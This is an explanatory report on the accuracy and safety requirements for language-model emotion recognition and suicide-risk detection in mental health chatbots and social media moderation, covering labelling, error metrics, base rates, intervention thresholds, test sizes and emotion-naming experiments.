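# Safety requirements for language-model emotion recognition in mental health support and social media moderation

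## What text emotion recognition is and where it is used

Text emotion recognition is the task of inferring from a piece of writing what emotion its writer feels or expresses. It is part of natural language processing, the field of computer science that deals with human language. Companies use it to follow public opinion and sort customer complaints. Two other uses carry more risk. Mental health tools, and general chatbots to which people bring their troubles, can use the inferred emotion to shape a reply or offer a helpline. Social media platforms can use it to decide what to do with a post. In both cases, the software acts on a guess about how someone feels. This report covers what a developer must show before deploying such a system: how accurate it has to be, which errors it must not make, and where an expert has to check the result.

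### Whose emotion, and in what terms

The input to text emotion recognition can be a word, a sentence, a turn in a conversation or a whole document, and the output can be one emotion or several (*Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, 2025). Deciding whose view of the emotion counts is harder. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) distinguishes what a person feels while writing a tweet, what a reader thinks that person feels, and what the writer is trying to convey. For the message "I'm fine", these may be three different emotions. Mohammad holds that no machine or human can fully determine a person's emotional state from their words. At best, a system captures what the writer means to convey or what readers perceive.

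Most datasets record what readers perceive, because people other than the writer supply the reference label, the answer against which a system is scored. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), a public competition in more than 30 languages, asked fluent speakers to rate each emotion in a text from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). An emotion counts as present if at least two raters give it 1 or more and the average exceeds 0.5. Suppose five people read a post, and two rate sadness 1 while the rest rate it 0. The average is 0.4, so the reference label omits sadness, although two of the five readers saw some. If one of those two had rated it 2, the average would be 0.6 and the label would include sadness. A system that scores well on such data has matched readers' ratings as combined by this kind of rule. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) instead collected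 Reddit posts whose writers name their own feelings, hid the emotion word, and used that word as the reference label.

Emotion words are one of the two usual ways to record an emotion. The psychologist Robert Plutchik proposed eight basic emotions in four opposing pairs: joy and sadness, anger and fear, trust and disgust, anticipation and surprise. Shu and colleagues found 251 different emotion words in the posts they studied. To compare them, they used a lexicon that links each word to Plutchik's eight emotions and to positive or negative sentiment, so that each word becomes a row of ten zeros and ones. "Angry" and "furious" get the same row. This is useful for treating near-synonyms as matches, but it loses intensity, which may be the most important thing to know about a person in crisis.

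Scales record an emotion's intensity. The usual three, as *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) defines them, are valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (submissive to dominant, or how much power or control the word suggests). *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) places contentment at 0.75, 0.22 and 0.564 on these scales and sadness at −0.896, −0.424 and −0.672, so sadness is unpleasant, low in energy and low in control. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes a word list with such scores for about 20,000 English terms. But a moderator or nurse can do little with three decimals, and people talk about their feelings in words. Mohammad defends categories on that ground, while noting that much of the theory behind "basic" emotions, such as a fixed facial expression for each, has lost credibility. Neither categories nor scales can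 represent suicidal thinking, because it is not an emotion.

### Trained classifiers and prompted models

A classifier is a program, often a small one, that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into a fixed set of labels. Facebook (2018) described a simple version, which it built to find posts expressing suicidal thoughts. The algorithm cut each training post into chunks of varying length and counted how often each chunk occurred in posts that expressed such thoughts and in posts that did not. It gave positive weights to chunks typical of the first group and negative weights to chunks typical of the second, then scored a new post using the weights of the chunks it contained. Newer classifiers start from a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language, which developers then fine-tune, or train further, on labelled examples. Their output is similar, with a number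 for each label in a fixed list.

A developer using a large language model can skip the training and ask in a written instruction, or prompt, which emotion the text expresses. This needs no labelled examples, and the developer can change the list of emotions by editing the prompt. However, the answer comes back as text and can change with the wording of the question. "Decision models", several of which appeared in September and October 2026, take a question with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each.

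*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) found that the best untrained systems scored on average about one point out of 100 lower than classifiers fine-tuned on the same dataset, though on single datasets either approach won by up to 22 points. Small classifiers can also work well. In *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025), a fine-tuned model with a billion parameters performed comparably to models 70 times its size. The choice between the two approaches tends to depend on whether the developer has labelled examples from the right setting and whether the next step needs a number.

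### One message, from text to action

Someone might write, "Handed in my notice today and found a good home for the dog. Everyone can stop worrying about me soon." The writer may be emigrating, or may be putting their affairs in order before a suicide attempt.

Suppose first that someone types the message to a chatbot. An emotion recogniser labels it "relief", and many readers would agree. A separate classifier for signs of suicide risk gives it a score of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is above the developer's threshold of 0.50, so the system acts. These numbers are made up, but companies describe the steps. In Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, a flag from such a classifier brings up a banner that points to helplines. Anthropic does not mention a human check before the banner appears in its December 2025 account.

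ChatGPT can alert a friend or relative whom an adult user has nominated in advance. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), when an automated system flags a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this contact. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, and the contact receives a short notice, without any of the chat, only if the reviewers share the concern. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour and concedes that a notice may misjudge what the person is going through. A reviewer who can see the user's earlier messages will probably dismiss a false alarm. The feature protects only users who set it up beforehand, and Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that a person in crisis may struggle to do so.

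The same two sentences could also appear as a post on a social platform. In the system that Facebook described in 2018 (and marked as possibly outdated in 2021), one classifier scored the post and another scored the comments below it. A comment such as "Are you OK?" would raise the score, while "When do you fly?" would suggest that the writer was only talking about a trip. A further algorithm combined the two scores with details such as the time of day and the day of the week. If the total was high enough, the post went to a trained member of staff. The writer saw offers of support on next opening Facebook only if that person judged them to be at risk. Meta's *Suicide prevention*, the current account from Facebook's parent company, reports that staff still review flagged posts and that software now ranks reported posts so that urgent ones come up first.

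At a threshold of 0.70, the chatbot would not have acted on the message. A lower threshold catches more people at risk but produces more false alarms. Facebook's engineers wanted few false alarms (their example was a student who exaggerates about homework), because each one delays reviewers in reaching a real case. They also combined several classifiers to miss as few real cases as possible.

### What can follow a flag

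From the least intrusive to the most, a system or the staff behind it can take these actions:

1. Change the tone. The chatbot replies more gently or asks how the user is. The user may not even notice.
2. Show a help banner. The user sees helplines or, in Claude, Anthropic also offers a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for moments when thoughts of suicide or self-harm come up. The user can ignore both.
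3. Bring in another person. This may be the contact whom a ChatGPT user chose, or a parent: Instagram alerts parents who supervise a teenager's account if the teenager repeatedly searches for terms about suicide. Under X's *Suicide and Self-harm policy*, the platform itself contacts someone whom others have reported as intending self-harm.
4. Restrict or remove the post. Meta's *Suicide, Self-Injury, and Eating Disorders* provides for adults-only limits, warning screens and, for content that encourages suicide, removal.
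5. Call the emergency services, who may then turn up at the door of a person who did not ask for them.

A more intrusive response is not necessarily more helpful. Meta lets people write about their own suicidal thoughts. If its staff took the message about the dog for a vague suicidal statement, its policy would be to offer help and limit the message to adults. When someone on a livestream says they intend to attempt suicide, Meta follows expert advice and leaves the stream running as long as it can, because a viewer may call for help. It cuts the stream when the threat turns into an attempt. Removing such content early would hide a warning that friends could act on. Mistakes also do more harm when the response is more intrusive. A needless banner is a brief distraction, while a needless police visit may frighten someone and teach them to write less openly. It would therefore make little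 sense to require the same accuracy for every response.

### Naming, detecting and responding

The message about the dog also shows why emotion recognition and distress detection are separate tasks. Distress detection means deciding whether a text shows a crisis or a risk of harm. A system can correctly identify the relief in the message but miss the danger. It can also encounter a furious rant about a landlord that involves no danger. Responding well is a third task. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

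Tools with different purposes need different evidence. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools that assess a person's state from tools that try to change it. Developers of an assessment tool should show that its results agree with other measures of the same state and relate to real outcomes. Developers of an intervention should show that it helps people and does no harm. Half of the 135 research papers examined relied only on standard technical scores, which cannot provide either kind of evidence. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews language models that measure psychological states by interviewing people or analysing their everyday writing. It concludes that the models cannot yet replace clinical judgement when the stakes are high. Muhammad and colleagues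 similarly warn that their datasets should not be used in health decisions without expert supervision.

This report uses two terms for errors. A missed cue is a sign of emotion or risk, in the text or its context, that the system does not detect. A system that classifies the message about the dog as good news has missed the cue in "stop worrying about me soon". An overgeneralised label is a common or broad emotion word used where a more specific or more intense one fits, such as "anxious" for a writer who is panicking and cannot catch their breath. Shu and colleagues found that models overused "anxious" and often gave "angry" for "furious" and "afraid" for "terrified". Each of these substitutions is small, but the last two make the writer sound less upset than they are.

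### Counting the errors

Suppose clinicians read 200 messages and judge that 40 show a risk of harm. A system flags 48 of the same 200.

| | Risk, according to clinicians | No risk, according to clinicians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the message | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| System does not flag it | 8 | 144 | 152 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the system catches: 32 of 40, or 80%. The other eight messages get no reaction. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the system correctly leaves alone: 144 of 160, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are true cases: 32 of 48, or 67%, so one flag in three is a false alarm. (Precision falls sharply when true cases are rarer than the one in five assumed here, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.)

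Plain accuracy, the share of all messages that the system gets right, is 176 of 200, or 88%, but a system that never flagged anything would still reach 80%. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects for this by giving the system in the table 85% and the one that never flags 50%. Studies with several emotions often report an F1 score, which combines precision *P* and sensitivity *S* as 2*PS*/(*P* + *S*). Here it is 0.73. Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for all the emotions, so rare emotions count as much as common ones.

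Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The system flags 24% of the messages and the clinicians flag 20%. Two raters flagging at random at those rates would still agree on 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.656 of the messages. The observed agreement is 0.88, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.656)/(1 − 0.656), or about 0.65. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the system that never flags would get. Researchers also use kappa to compare human labellers. Arnaout and colleagues had two people code the papers, and they describe the resulting kappa of 0.67 as substantial.

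All of these measures are calculated as if the reference label were correct. Facebook trained its classifier partly on its own reviewers' decisions, which applied the company's content rules. High sensitivity against such labels would mean that the software flags what the reviewers would have flagged, but it would not show how many of the writers were in danger.

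## How rare events limit what an accuracy figure can promise

The system that flagged 48 of 200 messages had a precision of 67%, but one in five messages in that example was a true case. People in crisis make up a far smaller share of the users of a chatbot or social platform. This share is called the base rate, and precision depends on it as much as on the quality of the software.

### From base rate to precision

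Call the base rate *b*, the sensitivity *S* and the specificity *C*. Out of *N* people, *bN* are true cases, and the system flags *SbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* people are not cases, and the system wrongly flags a share 1 − *C* of them. Precision is therefore:

precision = *Sb* / (*Sb* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *b*))

The system that checked the 200 messages had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If only one message in 100 were a true case, its precision would be 0.008/(0.008 + 0.099), or 7.5%.

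The same calculation is quicker with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a true case by *S*/(1 − *C*), which statisticians call the positive likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is 8, so a flag changes odds of 1 to 4 into 2 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 into 8 to 99. Medical studies often report this ratio because, unlike precision, it is calculated without the base rate.

### One million users

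OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity screens one million active users. At that rate, it flags 1,350 of the 1,500 true cases and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Of its 11,335 flags, 1,350 are correct, a precision of about 12%.

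Plain accuracy would even favour a system that never flags anyone, by 99.85% to 99.0%.

| Specificity | True cases flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,350 | 49,925 | 3% |
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1,350 | about 100 | 93% |

Better sensitivity would barely change the last column. A detector that caught all 1,500 cases at 99% specificity would still have a precision of 13%. When cases are this rare, precision depends almost entirely on tenths and hundredths of a per cent in the specificity, which developers seldom report and small tests cannot measure.

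What an accuracy figure means also depends on whether the developer counts messages or users. By the same OpenAI estimate, 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that base rate, the detector with 99% specificity has a precision of about 4%. A specificity of 99% per message is also much weaker than 99% per user, because each harmless message a user sends could trigger a false alarm. If each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, someone who sent 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Errors are probably not independent, since a novelist working on a bleak chapter may set off the detector repeatedly.

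OpenAI's estimate is uncertain for the same reason. OpenAI warns that it may change materially and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect when events are this rare. A method with 99.9% specificity would flag 0.1% of users even if none were at risk, and that is two thirds of the estimated 0.15%. The announcement gives no error rates for the method OpenAI used. If the true share were 0.05%, precision in the example would fall from 12% to 4%.

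A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose reviewers look at all 11,335 flagged users, confirm 90% of the true cases and dismiss 90% of the false alarms. That leaves 1,215 true cases and about 1,000 false alarms, a precision of 55%. The review takes a great deal of reading and misses 135 true cases, on top of the 150 that the detector never flagged. The gain also depends on reviewers having information that the detector lacked, such as what the user wrote last week. A second check that relies on the same words will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

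### What a false alarm costs

Whether a precision of 12% is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Let *q* be the probability that a flagged person is a true case, *B* the benefit of acting on a true case, and *H* the harm of acting on a false alarm. Acting brings an expected benefit of *qB* and an expected harm of (1 − *q*)*H*. It is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which is when

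*q* > *H*/(*H* + *B*)

Both quantities compare acting with doing nothing, so *B* must allow for the chance that the action fails to help someone who really is in danger, or makes things worse for them.

The values below are invented, in arbitrary units, to show how far apart the resulting thresholds can lie.

| Action | Harm of a false alarm (*H*) | Benefit in a true case (*B*) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
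| Show a help banner | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Alert a chosen contact | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Call the police | 1,000 | 1,500 | 40% |

A precision of 12% is easily high enough to justify showing the banner, borderline for alerting a contact, and far too low for calling the police. At 57%, calling the police would seem justified too, although 43 of every 100 visits would go to people who did not need one. But if the benefit of a visit were 500 instead of 1,500, the threshold would rise to 67% and the same detector would fall short. Testing the software cannot settle these values, because they are judgements about how a frightening visit affects someone and how often a visit saves a life.

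Precision is an average over everyone flagged, but the rule applies to each person, and someone who barely crosses the threshold is less likely to be a true case than the average flagged user. To apply the rule, a developer needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 30% of people who score 0.3, for example, are true cases. Raw scores are often not calibrated. If the developer calibrated the classifier on a dataset in which half the messages were true cases, the 0.64 score for the message about the dog means odds of 16 to 9 in that dataset. Among users with a base rate of 0.15%, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.3%, which is too low even for the banner in the table.

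Some medical services already set a threshold this way. OxMIS estimates the probability of suicide in people with severe mental illness. According to *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, an economic analysis found that using OxMIS in specialist care in England, with closer management for patients above a 1% risk, could save money and slightly improve health. Nearly all patients just above this threshold would not have died by suicide even without the extra care. The same article warns that this many false positives can cause alarm fatigue, in which staff stop taking alerts seriously.

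OpenAI's rules also set different conditions for different actions, though the company has not attached probabilities to them. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Under *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), it notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to other people. A user at risk of self-harm sees local crisis resources, and the parents of a teenager with a linked account may be notified after trained staff review the case. In the formula, loss of privacy is part of *H* and can be large enough to rule out an action.

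### Suicide prediction in primary care

Working out how accurate a real system should be requires real figures instead of invented units. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) uses published figures on costs, suicide rates and the effects of treatment to simulate American adults who have a primary care doctor. In the simulation, an algorithm picks out high-risk patients, a doctor gives each of them an extra assessment costing $76, and the patients then receive one of two interventions. A safety plan with follow-up calls costs $96 and cuts suicide attempts by 17%. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, costs $1,088 and cuts attempts by 53%. The team called a programme cost-effective if it cost the health system no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in good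 health.

At a specificity of 95%, the follow-up calls needed an algorithm with a sensitivity of only 17%, and the therapy needed one with 36%. The required precision for predicting an attempt was 0.8% for the calls and 1.7% for the therapy. The calls would therefore be cost-effective by this standard even with about 124 false alarms for each true case. Ross and colleagues concede that such values look low and compare them with ordinary medicine. American guidelines recommend offering blood thinners to patients with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of a stroke exceeds 0.6% to 2%, so most of those patients would not have had a stroke that year without the drugs.

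The study also shows that required precision varies less than required sensitivity between populations with different suicide risk. When the simulated risk was halved, the sensitivity needed for therapy doubled from 36% to 72%, but the required precision hardly changed. This is expected, because *H*/(*H* + *B*) contains neither the base rate nor the sensitivity. Required precision changes much more when the treatment changes. If therapy worked half as well as assumed, it would need a precision of 3.4% and a sensitivity of 74%. If the health system would pay only $50,000 for a healthy year of life, the calls would need a sensitivity of 57%.

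Those assumptions about treatment are the weak point, because most of the evidence on the interventions came from people who had sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt. Nobody had yet shown that calls or therapy help patients whom an algorithm flags at a routine appointment. The model also left out harms such as stigma, for lack of data. Ross and colleagues therefore considered large-scale use premature, though they thought existing algorithms were accurate enough for pilot projects.

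*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm treated in hospital, and reached a much harsher conclusion. In studies that followed a whole group of patients, the algorithms caught 45% of suicides at a specificity of 95%. With 0.7% of patients dying by suicide in a year, precision was 6%. The algorithms caught 46% of self-harm cases, with a precision of 17%. They predicted no better than the questionnaires that clinicians have used for decades. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias.

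The review also shows how a study's design can inflate an algorithm's apparent accuracy. In a case-control study, researchers choose people who harmed themselves and compare them with people who did not, often in equal numbers. For self-harm, the pooled sensitivity in such studies was 82%, against 46% in studies that followed a group. The design distorts precision even more. One Turkish study in the review tested an algorithm on 218 people, 45% of whom had attempted suicide, and found a precision of 84%. In the general population, where about 1.5% of people harm themselves in a year, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 9%. Spittal and colleagues illustrate the effect of rarity with a hypothetical algorithm whose likelihood ratio is 10, about the best of their pooled values. Its precision would be 66% for repeated self-harm among people who have just left hospital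 after harming themselves, 17% for suicide in the same group, and 0.1% for suicide in the general population.

This problem is not new. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) revisits a 1983 prospective study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false positives and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026) cites an analysis of 365 studies in which predictions of suicidal thoughts and behaviour were only slightly better than chance and had not improved in 50 years.

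Spittal's team and Ross's largely agree about the numbers but dispute what happens to the people whom the algorithm does not flag. A sensitivity of 45% at a specificity of 95% passes both economic tests. Ross and colleagues compare the programme with usual care, so each attempt it prevents is a gain, and the patients it misses are no worse off than before. Spittal and colleagues object that more than half of the people who go on to harm themselves would score as low risk and miss care that might have helped them. They would rather offer a proper assessment and follow-up care to everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm, without ranking patients first.

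Each argument holds in its own setting. A flag that adds something, such as a banner, to what everyone already gets can be worth having at low sensitivity. A score that decides who goes without help needs to miss very few people, and the algorithms in the review miss far too many. A developer who wants to rely on Ross's low thresholds should therefore be able to show that people below the threshold lose nothing. This is hard to show, because people do lose something if a low score leads a chatbot to drop its usual caution or a moderator to move on to the next post.

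### Predicting an act and detecting distress

Most of the algorithms in the review used health records, insurance claims or national registers to forecast an event weeks or months away. Distress detection starts from something a person has just written, which is different enough that the 45% sensitivity should not be applied to a chatbot. Spittal and colleagues also excluded studies whose only outcome was suicidal thoughts.

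A future act depends on things that have not happened yet, such as an argument, a drink or a phone call from a friend. Some of these are responses to the warning itself. If an alert brings help in time to prevent an attempt, the records count a correct warning as a false alarm. When someone has already put their distress into words, the evidence is in the text, and a careful reader can often find it. A good system could plausibly catch a large majority of explicit statements, but only data from real use can show how many it misses.

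Detection has its own weakness, though, because its reference label, "shows signs of suicidal intent", is a reader's opinion and not a recorded event like a death or a hospital admission. Its base rate is also higher, which makes detection easier. About 0.01% of the general population dies by suicide in a year, and OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for a single week is 15 times that. The two figures measure very different things, since most people who write about suicide do not die by it.

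That last fact changes the police example, in which a detector with a precision of 57% seemed to meet the 40% threshold. A true case for that detector is a person whose conversation contains explicit signs of planning or intent, but the benefit of a police visit depends on the person being in immediate danger. If one in 20 people with explicit signs were about to act, the probability that a flagged user was in immediate danger would be about 3%, far below 40%. Calling the police requires a prediction that the person will act, and such predictions have a poor record. Showing a helpline banner requires only detection, because someone who writes about wanting to die may well want the number whatever happens next.

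The base-rate arithmetic is the same for detection as for prediction, and the warning about tests in which half the cases are positive still applies. Many datasets of social media posts are balanced this way. A developer who quotes a precision from one of them should recalculate it for the setting where the tool will run.

### How many cases a test needs

In the examples so far, sensitivity and specificity were known. In practice, a developer estimates them from a test, and good tests are expensive because true cases are rare.

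A detector that catches all *n* true cases in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If its real miss rate is *m*, the chance of catching all *n* is (1 − *m*)*ⁿ*, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*. So a test with no misses shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a system catches all 30 true cases in a test, its miss rate could still be as high as 10%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes 300 cases without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. One miss among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. At OpenAI's estimated base rate, a team would have to review the conversations of 200,000 users to find 300 true cases in ordinary use.

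Many published tests are far smaller. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) compared language models on transcripts of helpline calls in Arabic and in machine-translated English. The test set held only 18 high-risk calls, so each call changes the sensitivity by more than five percentage points. The English model found 16 of them, a sensitivity of 89%, and the Arabic model found 12, or 67%. By a standard formula, the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 97% for the English model and from about 44% to 84% for the Arabic one. The study concludes that its data cannot show which language works better for high-risk calls. Even if a model had found all 18, its true miss rate could still have been 15%.

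Measuring specificity requires a large sample of its own. If a detector raises no false alarms on 100 harmless messages, its specificity may still be as low as 97%. Among the million users, that would mean about 30,000 false alarms and a precision of 4%. Supporting a specificity of 99.9% takes 3,000 harmless texts with no false alarms. These are easy to collect because nearly all ordinary texts are harmless, but they must include difficult cases such as song lyrics, crime novels, jokes about homework, news reports, and messages from people grieving for someone else.

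The rule of three also assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble those the system will meet. Developers usually find true cases by searching for keywords, taking texts that an earlier system flagged, or writing examples themselves, rather than by reading 200,000 users' conversations. A keyword search misses people who don't use the keywords, and a set of previously flagged texts excludes the cases that the earlier system missed. A detector can pass either kind of test and still overlook someone who signals risk indirectly, such as by mentioning that they have found a home for their dog. Deliberately hard cases have the opposite effect and make a system look worse than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to cause errors, and cautions that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic.

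Texts are not independent test cases when many of them come from the same few people. The dataset in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* has 1,635 posts by only 153 authors, and one of its categories has eight positive examples. A detector may make the same mistake on ten similar posts by one person, so those posts provide much less evidence than ten separate cases. Even if a detector caught all eight positive examples, its true miss rate could still be 30%.

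Developers need to test each group of users separately, because a result for adults who write in English gives little assurance about teenagers or people who write in Arabic. To be reasonably confident that the miss rate is at most 1% in each of ten such groups, a developer would need about 3,000 true cases in total, and the detector would have to catch every one.

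## Experiments on naming emotions in text

A test with 3,000 true cases is of little use if nobody can say which answers are right. No record shows what a person felt while writing a post, so researchers use the writer's own word, readers' votes or an expert's opinion as the reference label. These labels often differ, so a model can do badly against one and well against another.

### Who decides what the writer felt

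Lisa Feldman Barrett and other psychologists argue that the link between a feeling and its expression varies too much for anyone to read emotions reliably from outward signs. An angry person may scowl, smile or go quiet, and a person who scowls may only be concentrating. Much of the evidence concerns faces. Maria Gendron, Barrett and colleagues, for example, reported in 2014 that the emotions people see in a face vary by culture. Text has a similar problem, since a person may write "I'm fine" whether or not they are upset.

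Researchers who build datasets reply that readers do form impressions of a writer's emotions, and that anyone can count how often those impressions agree. If most readers see fear in a post, a system that also labels it as fear has learned something useful, whatever the writer felt. But this argument depends on readers agreeing, and agreement is weak when the emotion categories are narrow. In GoEmotions, a widely used dataset of 58,011 English comments from Reddit, three to five people labelled each comment using 27 emotions and "neutral". *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments. They partly agreed on 80.0%, and on the remaining 6.3% no two of them shared a label.

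Some of this disagreement comes from the list of labels, which includes similar emotions such as anger and annoyance. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which three groups of people labelled the same Reddit comments from different lists. Agreement, measured as the number of labels two people shared divided by the number that at least one of them had used, averaged 0.29 with a list of 11 emotions and 0.20 with a list of 30. However, people felt restricted on 33.5% of the comments with the short list and 11.6% with the long one. A short list produces agreement partly by forcing people to use labels that are too general. The third group used the long list after GPT-4 had removed the unlikely emotions for each comment. Their agreement was 0.28, and they felt restricted on only 13.9% of the comments.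 An agreement figure therefore means little unless the developer also gives the length of the list.

Readers can also agree with each other and still be wrong about the emotion the writer expressed. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025). They asked 123 American social media users to submit their own recent posts and mark which of the 28 GoEmotions labels each post expressed. Six strangers and five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled the same 729 posts.

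| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Sensitivity | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of the author's age group, gender and race | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Readers who differed on at least two of these | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

None of these scores is good. The models beat the human readers because they found more of the emotions that the posts' authors had marked, but their precision was no better. Models and readers both did well when a post contained a word such as "happy" or a phrase such as "thank you". They did badly on posts like "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Some authors chose "neutral" for posts that looked emotional to everyone else. More than half of the posts included images, so the experiment did not test text alone. The authors also reported what a post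 expressed, which may not be all that they felt.

Agreement between models is even weaker evidence. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), three people and three language models judged whether passages expressed a given emotion. The people were unanimous on 62.6% of the passages and the models on 85.2%. The models' majority verdict matched the people's on only 58.1% of passages, and two unrelated verdicts on a yes-or-no question would match about half the time. On passages where all three models agreed, the match rose to 65.8%. A developer who acts only when three models agree therefore gets much less confirmation than it seems.

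### Guessing a hidden emotion word

Shu and colleagues built EXPRESS, a dataset of Reddit posts with the writers' own emotion words blanked out, by searching for phrases such as "I feel" or "I am" followed by one of 271 emotion words. They excluded phrases about other people, such as "I feel he was sad". They collected about 33,700 posts from 6,930 forums, averaging 259 words each, and the blanks covered 251 of the 271 emotion words. Fourteen language models then filled in the blanks.

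The strictest of the three scores is the share of blanks that a model filled with the writer's exact word. The second counts a match only if the two words have identical basic-emotion profiles (the rows of ten zeros and ones). The third is an F1 score that gives partial credit for similar profiles. The table shows GPT-4o's results with four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Exact word | Whole profile | Profile F1 |
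|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.313 | 0.388 | 0.711 |
| Four random examples | 0.350 | 0.422 | 0.732 |
| Four examples from similar posts | 0.364 | 0.436 | 0.738 |
| "Think step by step" | 0.310 | 0.383 | 0.723 |

GPT-4o achieved the best results in the study, but it matched the writer's own word for the emotion only slightly more than a third of the time. Its answers were usually close, judging by F1 on emotion profiles, where random profiles would score only 0.322. Without examples, the 14 models scored between 0.051 and 0.318 on exact words. RoBERTa scored highest despite having only 125 million parameters, probably because it was built to fill in blanks. Giving GPT-4o more of the post did not help. On a sample of 1,000, it scored 0.348 with excerpts and 0.346 with the full text, which was almost four times as long.

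Asking models to reason step by step lowered the scores of most of them, although it often improves their arithmetic. Gemma-2-27B fell from 0.268 to 0.154 on exact words. Part of the loss occurred because the Gemma models often stopped answering in the required format. Larger models kept to the format, but some still did worse. Shu and colleagues suggest that such models rely on general knowledge of how people feel and overlook the details of the post. GPT-4o's score barely changed. None of the models had the long reasoning training that became common later, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

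The three best prompted models overused a few words, including "anxious", "frustrated", "overwhelmed" and "grateful". They often wrote "frustrated" where the writer had said "disheartened", "irritated" or "annoyed", and "anxious" where the writer had said "restless", "agitated" or "panicked". Each label is roughly right but misses a difference that could change the reply, since someone who is panicking may need help at once and someone who is restless probably does not.

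One reason for this may be that the researchers set the models to always give their most likely answer. Suppose that 30% of the people who write a certain kind of post call themselves anxious, 20% call themselves panicked, and the rest use a dozen other words. A model that always answers "anxious" will be right more often than with any other single word, but it will never identify the people who are panicking. This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the models did not overuse the words writers used most, such as "happy", "scared" and "sad".

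The profile score can miss the models' tendency to lower the intensity of an emotion. The best profile score, 0.436, counts "angry" for "furious" as correct because the two words share a profile. The exact-word score, by contrast, counts harmless swaps as errors, including the most common one, "grateful" for "thankful". A mental health tool also needs a measure of how often the system makes someone sound calmer than they are, which neither score provides.

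EXPRESS tests how well a model can infer a feeling that the text does not name. This is harder than real use in one respect, because a chatbot's users may name the feeling themselves, as in "I'm terrified." But every post in the test comes from someone who originally named the feeling, and people who cannot or will not name theirs may write differently.

### When experts prefer the model's word

A model's word for an emotion can differ from the writer's without being a mistake. Shu and colleagues took 213 posts for which GPT-4o's word and the writer's had different profiles, and showed both words to three experts with doctorates in psychology or related fields, without telling them which was whose. By majority vote, the experts preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89. They judged the two equally good for five, and reached no majority on the other 22.

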